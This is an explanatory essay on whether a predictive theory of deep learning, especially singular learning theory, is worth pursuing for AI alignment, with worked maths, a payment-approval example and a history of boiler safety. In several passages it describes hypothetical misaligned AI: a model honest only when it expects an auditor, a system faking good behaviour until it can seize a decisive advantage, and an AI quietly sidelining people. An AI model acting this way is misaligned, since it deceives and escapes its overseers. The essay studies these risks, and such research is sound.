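# Is a predictive theory of deep learning a worthwhile bet for AI alignment?

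## What is the bet on a predictive theory of deep learning?

Deep learning is the method developers use to build language models, image generators and most other advanced AI systems. A developer sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and runs a training procedure that changes the weights a little at a time until the network does well on a large collection of data. People wrote this procedure, so its steps are known, but researchers have no theory that lets them work out from the setup of a training run what kind of system it will produce. A predictive theory of deep learning would let them predict facts about the run or the finished network before training begins, and later check those predictions by measurement.

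AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Some alignment researchers think the field needs a predictive theory of deep learning, or at least large pieces of one, before AI systems become much more capable than people. Others expect theory to stay behind the engineering and prefer to rely on experiments with the models themselves. Supporters of the theory have called pursuing it a bet because nobody knows whether it will work out, and it takes time that could be spent on experiments.

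### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Making one starts with four choices, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task comes with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on its training data, and the learning rule changes the weights so as to lower it. In its simplest form the rule is

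θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate η scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data at each step. Developers of large models use refinements of SGD.

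Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network up to trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A network with hundreds of billions of weights that becomes good at predicting the next token has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. But it will continue any text in whatever way is likely, whether or not that helps the user.

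Post-training turns this text-continuer into an assistant by further adjusting the same weights. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers, which the network learns to imitate. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they would choose. Its score becomes a reward that the main network learns to increase, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, guided by a written list of principles. Developers also give rewards for tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests.

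None of these steps writes a trait into the model directly. Timaeus (2025), a research organisation that works on the theory of training, describes RLHF and Constitutional AI as ways of shaping behaviour indirectly by curating training data. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supports the work, Daniel Kunin, a co-author of the 2026 paper, contrasts neural networks with bridges. Civil engineers can trace how a choice affects whether a bridge stands because they design the bridge itself, whereas designers of neural networks choose only the conditions under which a network changes itself.

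That is one reason why nobody can write down the result in advance. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity: billions of weights affect one another, small changes in the settings can alter the course of training, and nobody has a compact description of what is in the data. Hidden information has little to do with it, since a developer can record every weight and gradient. Training on rewards adds a further complication because the model learns from its own attempts, so a habit it picks up early influences what it sees later. A few aggregate numbers can be predicted, but to find out what else a recipe produces, developers generally still have to run it and examine the model.

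### Five things a theory might predict

"Predicting the outcome of training" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

| What the theory predicts | A question for before the run | How one would check the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | How low will the loss be with ten times the computing power? | Measure it |
| Good training settings | Which learning rate suits a network this wide? | Try neighbouring settings |
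| When an ability appears | At what size or stage will the model add two-digit numbers? | Test at intervals |
| Internal structures | Which mechanisms will form inside the network, and in what order? | Examine the network's internals |
| Dispositions | Will the model be honest, or pursue some goal of its own? | Observe it across many situations |

The firmest theoretical results are about loss and training settings. Loss falls along a regular curve as developers add data, computing power and weights, and a scaling rule called maximal-update parametrization (μP) lets them tune settings on a small network and reuse them on a large one. Abilities are harder to predict because loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, so developers cannot tell from a future model's loss which skills it will have.

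Internal structures are the parts of a network that carry out its computation. For example, Timaeus reports observing attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, specialize in roles such as matching brackets. Dispositions are stable tendencies of the whole model across many situations, and the standard example is honesty.

Alignment depends most on internal structures and dispositions. A model that routinely tells the truth can give the same answers in training, and so have the same loss, as one that tells the truth only when it expects someone to check. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore behave differently on new inputs. Developers can usually discover an ability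 by asking the model to use it, but a disposition may matter most in a situation that nobody can safely set up as a test, so a theory's forecasts about dispositions will be the hardest to verify.

Success in one row of the table is thus weak evidence about success in another. Simon and colleagues divide the study of networks into physics, biology and psychology, and place a model's personality and goals in psychology. They acknowledge that their own level, physics, is the farthest from it.

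### Who is making the bet

The word "bet" appears in *Science of Deep Learning*, an agenda on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The agenda rests on the view that alignment researchers need to know in much more detail how networks arrive at their final weights. Its questions include whether researchers can predict some of a model's abilities from facts about the training process alone, and what further training does to the mechanisms already inside a network. The agenda's author claims no ownership of the idea and says that others in the field were already using the name. The same ideas appear in a working document, *Marius' alignment agenda*, whose writer credits a chat with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah for the part on the science of deep learning.

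The author describes the agenda as a bet on neural networks and SGD. On this view, the dangerous systems will be networks trained with some variant of SGD, and the insights that alignment needs will come from understanding that kind of training. The bet assumes more than agent foundations, which studies any agent with goals regardless of how it was built, but less than research tied to one network design. The author counts a verbal rule as theory if its predictions come true, and would consider even decent educated guesses progress.

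Timaeus has bet more heavily on one mathematical theory. The organisation, which announced itself in late October 2023, works mainly on singular learning theory (SLT), founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads its belief over many possible weight settings and shifts that belief as data come in. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different weight settings give the same function. Daniel Murfet set the research agenda while he was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

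Murfet and his collaborators' programme, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms inside a network during training, and looks in particular for sudden reorganisations. If unwanted values or abilities also form in identifiable steps, developers might detect those steps as they happen and intervene. The fuller plan is to link patterns in the data, the shape of the loss as a function of the weights, the path that training takes across that shape, and the algorithms in the finished network. The researchers' main instrument is the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a solution is. However, SLT describes an idealised Bayesian learner, while developers use SGD, and the group began with only a conjecture that sudden changes in Bayesian learning and in SGD training are the same kind of event.

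In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because a startup already had the name Sequent (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, by August Resolution had merged with Timaeus and had nearly 30 staff and a $160 million grant. It is pursuing several lines of theory and experiment, and its founders say that all of them could fail. They want what they call a priori confidence, which means having good reasons to expect, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that its good behaviour in testing will carry over to the world. They aim for a better theory of deep learning than exists now, but not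 a complete one.

Fourteen researchers, most of them just out of their doctorates at places such as Berkeley, Harvard and Stanford, wrote the 2026 learning-mechanics paper after a week-long retreat that Jamie Simon organised to share ideas. They propose a mathematical theory of training, modelled on physics, that would predict aggregate quantities rather than individual weights, and they offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. Safety is one of their three motives, along with scientific curiosity and practical engineering. They hope to help with safety largely by giving firmer foundations to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside trained networks. They regard the SLT community as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

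The groups overlap less than that suggests. One of the ten open problems in the 2026 paper is why some optimisers, or learning rules, work better than others. The Alignment Forum agenda gives almost the same question as an example of deep learning science that is only vaguely relevant to alignment. A theorist can therefore make real progress by the standards of learning mechanics without helping alignment researchers.

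### Who declines it

Many researchers doubt that theory will ever describe large models, and the record so far supports them. Capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades, but the systems they can analyse exactly are very simple compared with a language model. The organisers of a 2026 ICLR workshop, *Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning*, note that rigorous theorems about training have so far covered only over-simplified settings. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's chief technology officer, recalls that over the past five or ten years practitioners came to regard theory as close to useless, although theorists had understood some earlier machine learning methods quite well. Simon and colleagues concede that developers still train networks by methods they found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They reply that deep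 learning's success is recent, that theorists can now test ideas quickly against working systems, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop.

Another doubt is that equations for a model's weights may be too low-level to explain its behavior, which is what people care about, just as nobody explains a person's character from atomic physics. The researchers who propose learning mechanics acknowledge this gap and answer that research will be needed at every level, with interpretability linking the levels.

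A different group thinks experiments suffice, or at least that they are the best use of the time available. The large AI companies work much like this. Their researchers train a model, test it, and correct the faults they find with more training. Resolution's founders disagree with this group and call the approach reactive, but they admit that its methods work. They do not dwell on one of its advantages, which is that experimenters study the actual model and the training method that produced it, while theorists usually study an idealisation and must then argue that it holds. The ICLR organisers are somewhere between the camps. They want controlled experiments that can confirm or refute theories, as a complement to proving theorems.

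Some alignment researchers would welcome a theory but would not spend their own field's effort on it. Their reasons are that academics already work on why networks generalise, that progress has been slow, and that a theory of training may also help companies build more capable models sooner. If the main difficulty in alignment is specifying the right goals, a theory of SGD might not address it. The Alignment Forum agenda's author accepts most of these points but expects the work to help alignment more than capabilities.

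### What would have to be true

The bet comes down to four claims, and the full payoff requires all of them.

1. **A predictive theory is possible.** It has to reach internal structures and dispositions, since a theory that stopped at loss and training settings would leave the alignment question open. Simon and colleagues argue for a theory of aggregate quantities and say plainly that it should not try to describe everything.
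2. **It arrives in time.** It must be ready before developers train systems whose misalignment could do great harm. Here the supporters' own timetables conflict. Simon and colleagues expect a theory to solve their ten open problems within the next decade and think that building up to language models will take considerable time. Resolution's founders plan around the next two to three years, which is why they are putting so much into automating research.
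3. **It covers the training methods then in use.** The best mathematical account of the learning rate that Simon and colleagues describe applies when the network sees the whole dataset at every step, and theorists have not fully extended it to SGD or to the optimisers that developers prefer for large models. They also leave open whether solvable models can usefully cover reinforcement learning, on which post-training relies. Developers may change their methods again before theorists catch up.
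4. **It tells developers something that tests cannot.** If a theory only reproduced what an evaluation had already found, it would be good science and of little use to alignment. It has to support conclusions about situations that developers cannot stage.

If each of the four claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 per cent. But the claims are not independent. An early theory would leave more time to extend it to new training methods, so the combined chance would probably be higher on the same 70 per cent estimates. A partial theory may also be useful. Resolution's founders think that work on SLT could show when in training an intervention has the most effect, while other methods, such as having AI systems debate one another before a judge, would determine what behaviour to aim for. This would require much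 less than a full explanation of why a given model ends up honest, and developers could try it in post-training within the next few years.

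## Why might alignment need a theory of training?

The case for a theory rests on the claim that developers cannot learn from testing alone how a model will behave in situations unlike the tests. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a full version of the argument in five steps.

1. Developers align models indirectly, by shaping the training data.
2. Data affect behaviour only through internal structure. The network forms mechanisms during training, and those mechanisms compute every later answer.
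3. Different structures can fit the same data equally well, which machine learning researchers call underspecification.
4. Good results on the training data, or on tests that resemble them, therefore leave behaviour in new situations open.
5. Developers who want assurance about new situations must understand how data produce structure and how structure produces behaviour.

Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a co-author, defended the claim about data in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. He argued that every alignment technique in use is an ordinary deep learning technique with different data. He added that changing the data gives very different models even when the architecture is fixed, and that different architectures often form similar internal representations from the same data.

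The description fits reinforcement learning less closely, where the model's own attempts supply much of the data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that any theory will have to account for this.

Developers also can't avoid trouble just by removing bad examples, because some unwelcome lessons may be accurate. A very capable system could learn from its data that people make worse decisions than it does, and might then sideline them without ever openly contradicting them. Daniel Murfet has called this possibility the Queen's dilemma.

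### Two rules that agree in training

Suppose a company trains a network to approve or refuse payment requests, and wants it to approve every request that a manager has signed. In the training data, every signed request happens to be for less than $1,000 and every unsigned request for more. At least two rules fit all the data: approving signed requests and approving requests for less than $1,000.

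| Request | Rule A: approve if signed | Rule B: approve if under $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200, signed (in training) | Approve | Approve |
| $5,000, unsigned (in training) | Refuse | Refuse |
| $5,000, signed (new) | Approve | Refuse |
| $200, unsigned (new) | Refuse | Approve |

The company could test the network on a thousand more requests like those in training and see no errors under either rule. A single unsigned request for $200 would show which rule it had learned. But a large network could have learned any of an enormous number of rules, and testers include only the cases they think of. Some cases are also hard to set up. If the network had learned to refuse improper payments only when an auditor might see the decision, the company would have to make the test look as if no auditor could see it.

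Hoogland distinguishes this problem from a milder one, in which two models have the same loss but give different answers on the training data. This can happen because the loss is only an average, and a developer can discover it by reading the answers. The payment network is a harder case because the two rules give identical answers throughout training and differ only afterwards.

The example proves that more than one rule can fit the same training data, but not that training often picks the wrong one. SGD does not pick at random among the rules that fit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves call fine-tuning and RLHF surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants, and those assistants respond sensibly to many requests that were not in the training data.

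Their reasons for worry are less direct. They cite 2023 studies in which further training easily undid a model's safety training, and they infer that safety training leaves only shallow structures. The studies are evidence that a later developer can reverse the training, not that the model would misbehave by itself in an unfamiliar situation. They also argue that a shortcut which satisfies the developers most of the time may be simpler than the full range of human values, and singular learning theory offers a reason why training might settle on a simpler, worse solution. Only evidence about large models can show how often this happens in them.

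### The first high-stakes attempt

When developers find that a model has learned the wrong rule, they can usually retrain it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that they will eventually be unable to do this for some aspects of a system's design. At some point an AI system may be able to do scientific research by itself and use the results to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, an option it never really had during training and testing. If it takes that option, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

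Soares compares this to a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator and first lets him play dictator in his home town. Bob behaves well, but his neighbours could still have stopped him, so the trial is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands an army. Developers could try to improve the test with a simulation in which the model believes its chance has come. Soares grants this, but points out that they would then be relying on a theory to establish that the model's state in the simulation matches its state in the real situation.

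Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, worries in *AGI Ruin* that people will make the first alignment attempt that counts before they have found methods that work well. He does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. His example is the sigmoid, the function most neural networks used for decades to determine how strongly each unit responds to its input. It passed gradients badly through many layers. A much simpler function, max(x, 0), works far better, yet researchers took decades to find and adopt it.

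The argument applies even if an AI system is not faking its good behaviour. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the system's motivations must still carry over safely to new inputs on the first safety-critical try.

This weakens the case for relying on theory as well as tests, as Soares says. Newtonian mechanics predicted well for two centuries, but it would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. A theory of deep learning that had passed every laboratory check could also fail when conditions changed. It would improve on a collection of test results only if it correctly described what changes between the laboratory and the world. Soares also wants a theory of how a finished artificial mind thinks, while Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want one of how training forms it, and success with one would not guarantee success with the other.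 Soares is pessimistic about the whole project, partly because he expects a science of AI to make systems more capable before it makes them safe.

Much depends on how suddenly AI systems gain abilities and access. If they gain them gradually, developers will see many failures that do limited harm before they face an irreversible one. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a point at which rising capabilities break the habits that had kept a system aligned. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* considers such a break relatively unlikely and is more hopeful than Soares about trial and error. It would still direct research at the worlds where trial and error fails, because catastrophe is much more probable in them. It also expects some regularities in how networks learn to hold for future systems even if today's alignment techniques do not. That is a sensible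 reason to put some effort into theory, but a much weaker claim than that alignment needs one.

### Why experiment might be enough

People who doubt the need for a theory can point to the history of machine learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that developers reached present capabilities with essentially no theoretical understanding of how structure relates to generalisation. Current alignment methods also came mainly from experiment, and on this view developers can keep improving them by experiment as models become more capable.

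Trial and error is better suited to improving capabilities than to alignment, because a model that lacks an ability fails the test for it, while a model that behaves well only in familiar conditions may pass every test its developer thinks of.

Proponents argue from the history of the steam engine, which engineers developed by tinkering, with little theory. As they raised pressures and temperatures, engines exploded and killed people, and governments in Britain and France investigated. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, a deeper understanding of thermodynamics became necessary for safety. Hoogland's talk describes a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people. A House of Commons committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron in place of cast iron. In Hoogland's account, the committee also asked for research into how engines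 behave at higher pressures, and the theory came some decades later. He compares pressure tests with today's tests for dangerous capabilities in AI, which he thinks will not be enough in the long run.

### What made boilers safer

The dates do not fit this story well. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) formulated the second law of thermodynamics around 1850. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded explosions of stationary boilers killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the rise, but deaths also grew faster than the horsepower in use. They began to fall only around 1870. In 1881–85 they averaged 33 a year, down from 71 a year in the 1860s, although industry was using many more boilers.

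Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain. He lists better ways of bracing and joining the plates and, perhaps most important, mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865. He also suggests private inspection, better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. He does not list thermodynamics. Inspection probably did not cause most of the fall, since independent inspectors covered fewer than a fifth of British boilers in 1870 and the firms that paid for them tended to be the careful ones. Parliament did little. It did not adopt the 1817 committee's proposal to inspect passenger steamboats, and the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

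Many boiler accidents had little to do with gaps in the physics. Some users put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of a set of boilers.

American steamboats provide a better test because there are estimates of how far people travelled on them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) compiles yearly figures for the western rivers. In those figures, boiler explosions averaged about 23 per billion person-miles in 1835–37, 7 in 1849–51 and 2 in 1858–60. The rate had already fallen by about two-thirds before Congress passed its first strong safety law in 1852. An 1838 law had set up inspections, but inspectors often carried them out carelessly or fraudulently, and the paper found no effect from that law.

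The 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and pumping it up to one and a half times its working pressure. It also let them license engineers and required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. From the earlier trend, the economists projected 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 4 in 1860, but the actual rate was about 2 in both years. They credit the law, and the pressure tests especially, with much of the difference. However, they have only eight years of data after the law, and other improvements were spreading at about the same time.

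One of these improvements was the "doctor" pump. The older pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat docked, while the fires kept burning. Engineers knew that explosions often followed low water, but they misunderstood why. The new pump kept the boilers supplied at the dock, so it removed the danger whether or not the crew understood it.

Scientists did contribute to boiler safety. Between 1831 and 1836 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to run experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the belief that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, when many people had thought it caused a violent rise. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have done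 more for safety than regulation did, but their statistics do not test this. One reason to doubt it is that few river engineers knew of the findings before 1849, when the government issued 10,000 copies of a report summarising them. By then the risk had been falling for two decades. In any case, the Franklin Institute's work was experimental, and a modern empiricist would gladly fund its equivalent.

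The historical account most favourable to the proponents comes from *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. She writes that engineers soon learned a great deal about thermodynamics and the action of steam in the cylinder, but understood little about how pressure built up in the boiler or what corrosion did to the boiler. Safety devices failed for that reason, and accident rates fell quickly once engineers did understand, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. If she is right, engineers needed a practical understanding of boilers, which the general theory of heat did not supply. The steamboat figures also suggest that engineers made a good deal of progress before they had that understanding. Official science could even backfire. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers resisted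 the Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced under the 1852 law, and treats it as a failure of "scientific technology".

Boiler explosions remained common in the United States long after physicists had settled the theory. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 in 1880, with 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). By its own account, the company wrote standards that became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers says this disaster proved the need for boiler laws, and the society published its first construction code in 1915. In the ten years from 1992, boilers and other pressure vessels in North America killed fewer than 13 people a year on average,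 and human error was the main cause of accidents, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. Steel, welding and automatic controls also improved over the century, and electric motors replaced most steam engines, so we can't tell how much the code contributed to the fall in deaths.

Cracks in old boilers give the proponents a better example than thermodynamics. Many old boilers have lap seams, riveted joints where one plate overlaps the next, and cracks can grow there unseen for decades. Farm Collector, a magazine for people who restore old machinery, warns that hammer tests do not reliably find these cracks and that careful operation does not prevent them, which is why the ASME code restricts old lap-seam boilers. Engineers had to know how the cracks form before they could see that a boiler that passed its test might still be dangerous.

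Pressure tests also depend on some theory, though a modest one. If a boiler holds at 150 pounds per square inch, engineers can be confident that it would hold at 100 on the same day, because higher pressure puts more strain on the metal. No one knows of a comparable quantity to raise when testing a language model. A developer can make the tests longer or more hostile, but a model that passes them may still fail in milder situations.

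On the whole, the steam record supports the empiricists. Better materials, practical fixes and pressure tests account for most of the safety gains that historians can explain, and thermodynamics accounts for little. But steam engineers had advantages that AI developers may not have. Each explosion was local, investigators could examine the wreckage, and the public tolerated hundreds of deaths a decade while engineers learned. Nuclear power, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention, supports their case better, because physicists understood a good deal about chain reactions before they built the first reactor in 1942. However, they needed that theory to build a reactor at all, whereas developers can already build capable AI systems without such a theory.

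### The weakest step

The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which infers the need for a theory of training from the limits of testing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are right that matching the training data does not determine how a network will behave on other inputs. But a developer might learn which rule a trained network follows by examining its mechanisms, without knowing how training produced them. The developer could also monitor the model, restrict what it is allowed to do, and loosen those restrictions slowly.

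Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues include interpretability in the understanding they call for. This makes their conclusion more plausible but less specific, because much interpretability research doesn't use a theory of training. The other half of their programme, which they call patterning, does seem to need one, since it means knowing in advance which patterns in the data will produce which behaviour. Developers would have to rely on patterning if large networks proved too complex to interpret after training, or if it were too dangerous to train a harmful model and then inspect it, but neither condition is certain.

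More modestly, theory might help developers predict which changes of situation are most likely to break a model's good behaviour, so that they could test for those changes. Boiler inspectors in the 1850s had this kind of knowledge about pressure, and it was enough to make a simple test informative.

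## What does singular learning theory predict, and has it been right?

The payment network could have learned either of two rules that fitted all its training data. Singular learning theory (SLT) predicts that an idealised Bayesian learner will favour the simpler of two such rules, in a precise sense of "simple". It also predicts that, until the learner has seen enough data, it will favour a simpler rule even if that rule fits slightly worse.

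Experiments on small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, have mostly agreed with the theory about the direction of effects. In most of them, though, researchers already knew the result and used the theory to explain it. The best exceptions are from 2026, and even these relied on measurements of already trained networks.

### How a Bayesian learner weighs its options

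A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), its initial belief in each setting w of the weights, and multiplies this by the probability that w gives to the data. After n samples its belief, called the posterior, is proportional to

exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w)

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of w on those samples. The exponential punishes small differences severely. With 10,000 samples, an average loss that is only 0.001 higher costs a setting a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

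Many parameter settings of a neural network give the same function, so singular learning theory compares whole regions of settings. A region's share of the posterior depends on its minimum loss and on the volume of settings with loss close to that minimum. A broad basin can outweigh a deeper but narrower one because it contains many more low-loss settings.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how much room the weights have to vary near a minimum without raising the loss much. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, so a smaller λ means more room. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε while w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the basin is flatter and λ is 1/4.

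In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast episode hosted by Filan, Murfet considers a loss that is the sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights. Its LLC is 5. If only eight of the weights affect the loss, the LLC is 4. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, one whose weights can change in more directions without affecting the loss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated excess loss is halved.

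The formula for a region's share follows in two steps. After n samples, the learner tolerates an excess loss of only about 1/n, so the useful volume of U is about n to the power −λ(u). Multiply this by exp(−nL(u)), the penalty for the loss at the bottom, and take the negative logarithm:

F(U) ≈ nL(u) + λ(u) log n

F is the region's free energy, and the learner puts most of its probability where F is lowest. Watanabe proved the expansion under certain technical conditions. In a classical statistical model, where every weight matters, λ is half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be much lower than that.

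### When the simpler solution wins

Suppose u is simple and v is accurate. The loss at u is higher by Δℓ, and the LLC at v is higher by Δλ. The learner prefers the region around u as long as

nL(u) + λ(u) log n < nL(v) + λ(v) log n

Moving the losses to one side and the LLCs to the other gives nΔℓ < Δλ log n, or

n / log n < Δλ / Δℓ

Because n/log n grows with n, the posterior eventually favors the more accurate solution. The switch comes when n/log n equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. If the LLC gap is 10 and the loss gap is 0.01, that ratio is 1,000, and the switch comes at about 9,100 samples, using natural logarithms.

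| Samples | Cost of the simple solution's higher loss | Cost of the accurate solution's higher LLC | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | Overwhelmingly for the simple one |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91 | About 3 to 1 for the simple one |
| 9,200 | 92 | 91.3 | About 2 to 1 for the accurate one |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99 | Overwhelmingly for the accurate one |

With a loss gap of 0.001, the switch would come at about 117,000 samples. A gap ten times smaller thus delays it almost thirteenfold.

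The switch is also abrupt. After hardly wavering for thousands of samples, the learner reverses its preference within a few hundred. In classical statistics, the learner's belief instead narrows steadily around one answer. These jumps, which SLT researchers call "phase transitions", are the theory's most distinctive prediction.

The rule leaves out the smaller terms in Watanabe's expansion, on the assumption that they cancel between the two regions. One of these terms grows as log log n, and others do not grow with n. If they favoured the simple solution by 10 units in the example, the switch would come at about 10,200 samples, a modest change. In a large network they could matter far more. The logarithm of a trillion is only about 28, so a constant difference thirty times the LLC gap would outweigh the LLC term even after a trillion samples. Murfet told Filan that for this reason the theory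 alone could not establish that phase transitions occur even in toy systems.

### If the simpler solution is the wrong one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the rule to a simple but misaligned solution and a complex but aligned one. They suppose that the developers have perfectly specified what they want, so the aligned solution has the lowest loss. A Bayesian learner would still favour the misaligned one until it had seen enough data to cross the threshold. They add that pruning and quantisation, which shrink a finished model, also give up some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

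If both solutions fit the data equally well, the loss gap is zero, so more data never causes a switch and the odds in favour of the simpler solution keep growing. If approving every request under $1,000 were simpler than checking for a signature, more training data of the same kind would make a Bayesian learner more confident in the wrong rule. The company would have to add a different kind of example, such as an unsigned request for $200, or change the mix of its data to alter the LLCs.

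The argument assumes that the misaligned solution is the simpler one, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect many shortcuts are. But a model that is honest only when it expects a check has to keep track of whether anyone is checking, which may make it more complex than a model that is always honest. The same formula would then favour the honest model. To settle this, researchers would have to measure the LLCs of both solutions, and so far they have measured much simpler things.

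### Measuring the LLC

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a transformer from its definition, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at the trained weights w\* and let them wander, using a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill on the loss and adds random noise, while a weak pull towards w\* keeps them in the neighbourhood. The estimate is

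λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w\*)

where β controls how strongly the loss holds the weights down against the noise. In a flat basin, the walk finds many places with low loss, so the estimate is low. For a bowl made of d squares, the noise raises the average loss by d/(2nβ), and the formula gives d/2, as it should.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used eight walks of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each. The estimates for one training run took about an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

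The estimate can go wrong in several ways. The formula assumes that w\* is at a minimum of the loss, but researchers also apply it in the middle of training, when the weights are probably not at one. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports stable estimates there if the pull towards w\* is strong enough. The result also depends on the step size, so researchers try many values and look for a range in which the estimate hardly changes. A walk may also be too short. A standard check suggested that most of Carroll and colleagues' walks had not settled, but they disregarded the check as oversensitive because the estimates drifted by less than 1 per cent in 16 of 25 cases and less than 2 per cent in 22.

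Even when the walk settles, its estimate may be wrong, and no one can check it against the true LLC of a transformer because that value is unknown. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) therefore don't claim in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that their estimates are accurate. They do have reason to trust the order of the estimates, so if one part of a network gets a higher estimate than another, its true LLC is probably higher too.

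A more basic difficulty in using the theory to predict training is that the free-energy formula requires the LLC of each competing solution, which researchers can estimate only from a network that has already found that solution. The scaling rule μP, by contrast, gives developers a number they can use before the large run starts.

### Stages in small transformers

The first studies on language used the LLC to detect stages of training. Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and a regression model with about 50,000, and estimated the LLC at many points during training. They drew a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes inside the networks that matched these stages.

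In the first stage, which lasted 900 steps, the language model learned which token tends to follow which. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the next two stages, up to about step 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "the cat" has already appeared, for example, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

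Researchers had already described the induction circuit in 2022, so SLT did not predict it. The study tested whether a number computed without any knowledge of circuits would identify the right moments in training, and for most stages it did. Runs from other random starting points gave similar boundaries between stages. In the regression model, the usual measures of the loss's curvature showed no clear boundaries.

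The study also found that the estimated LLC fell in the language model's third stage and in two stages of the regression model. This was unexpected, because in the theory's usual account the LLC rises as a learner trades simplicity for accuracy. The result does not contradict the free energy formula, since a falling LLC lowers the free energy if the loss stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues regard a full theoretical account of these stages as an open problem, and they leave open whether changes in the LLC cause the changes in the network or merely accompany them.

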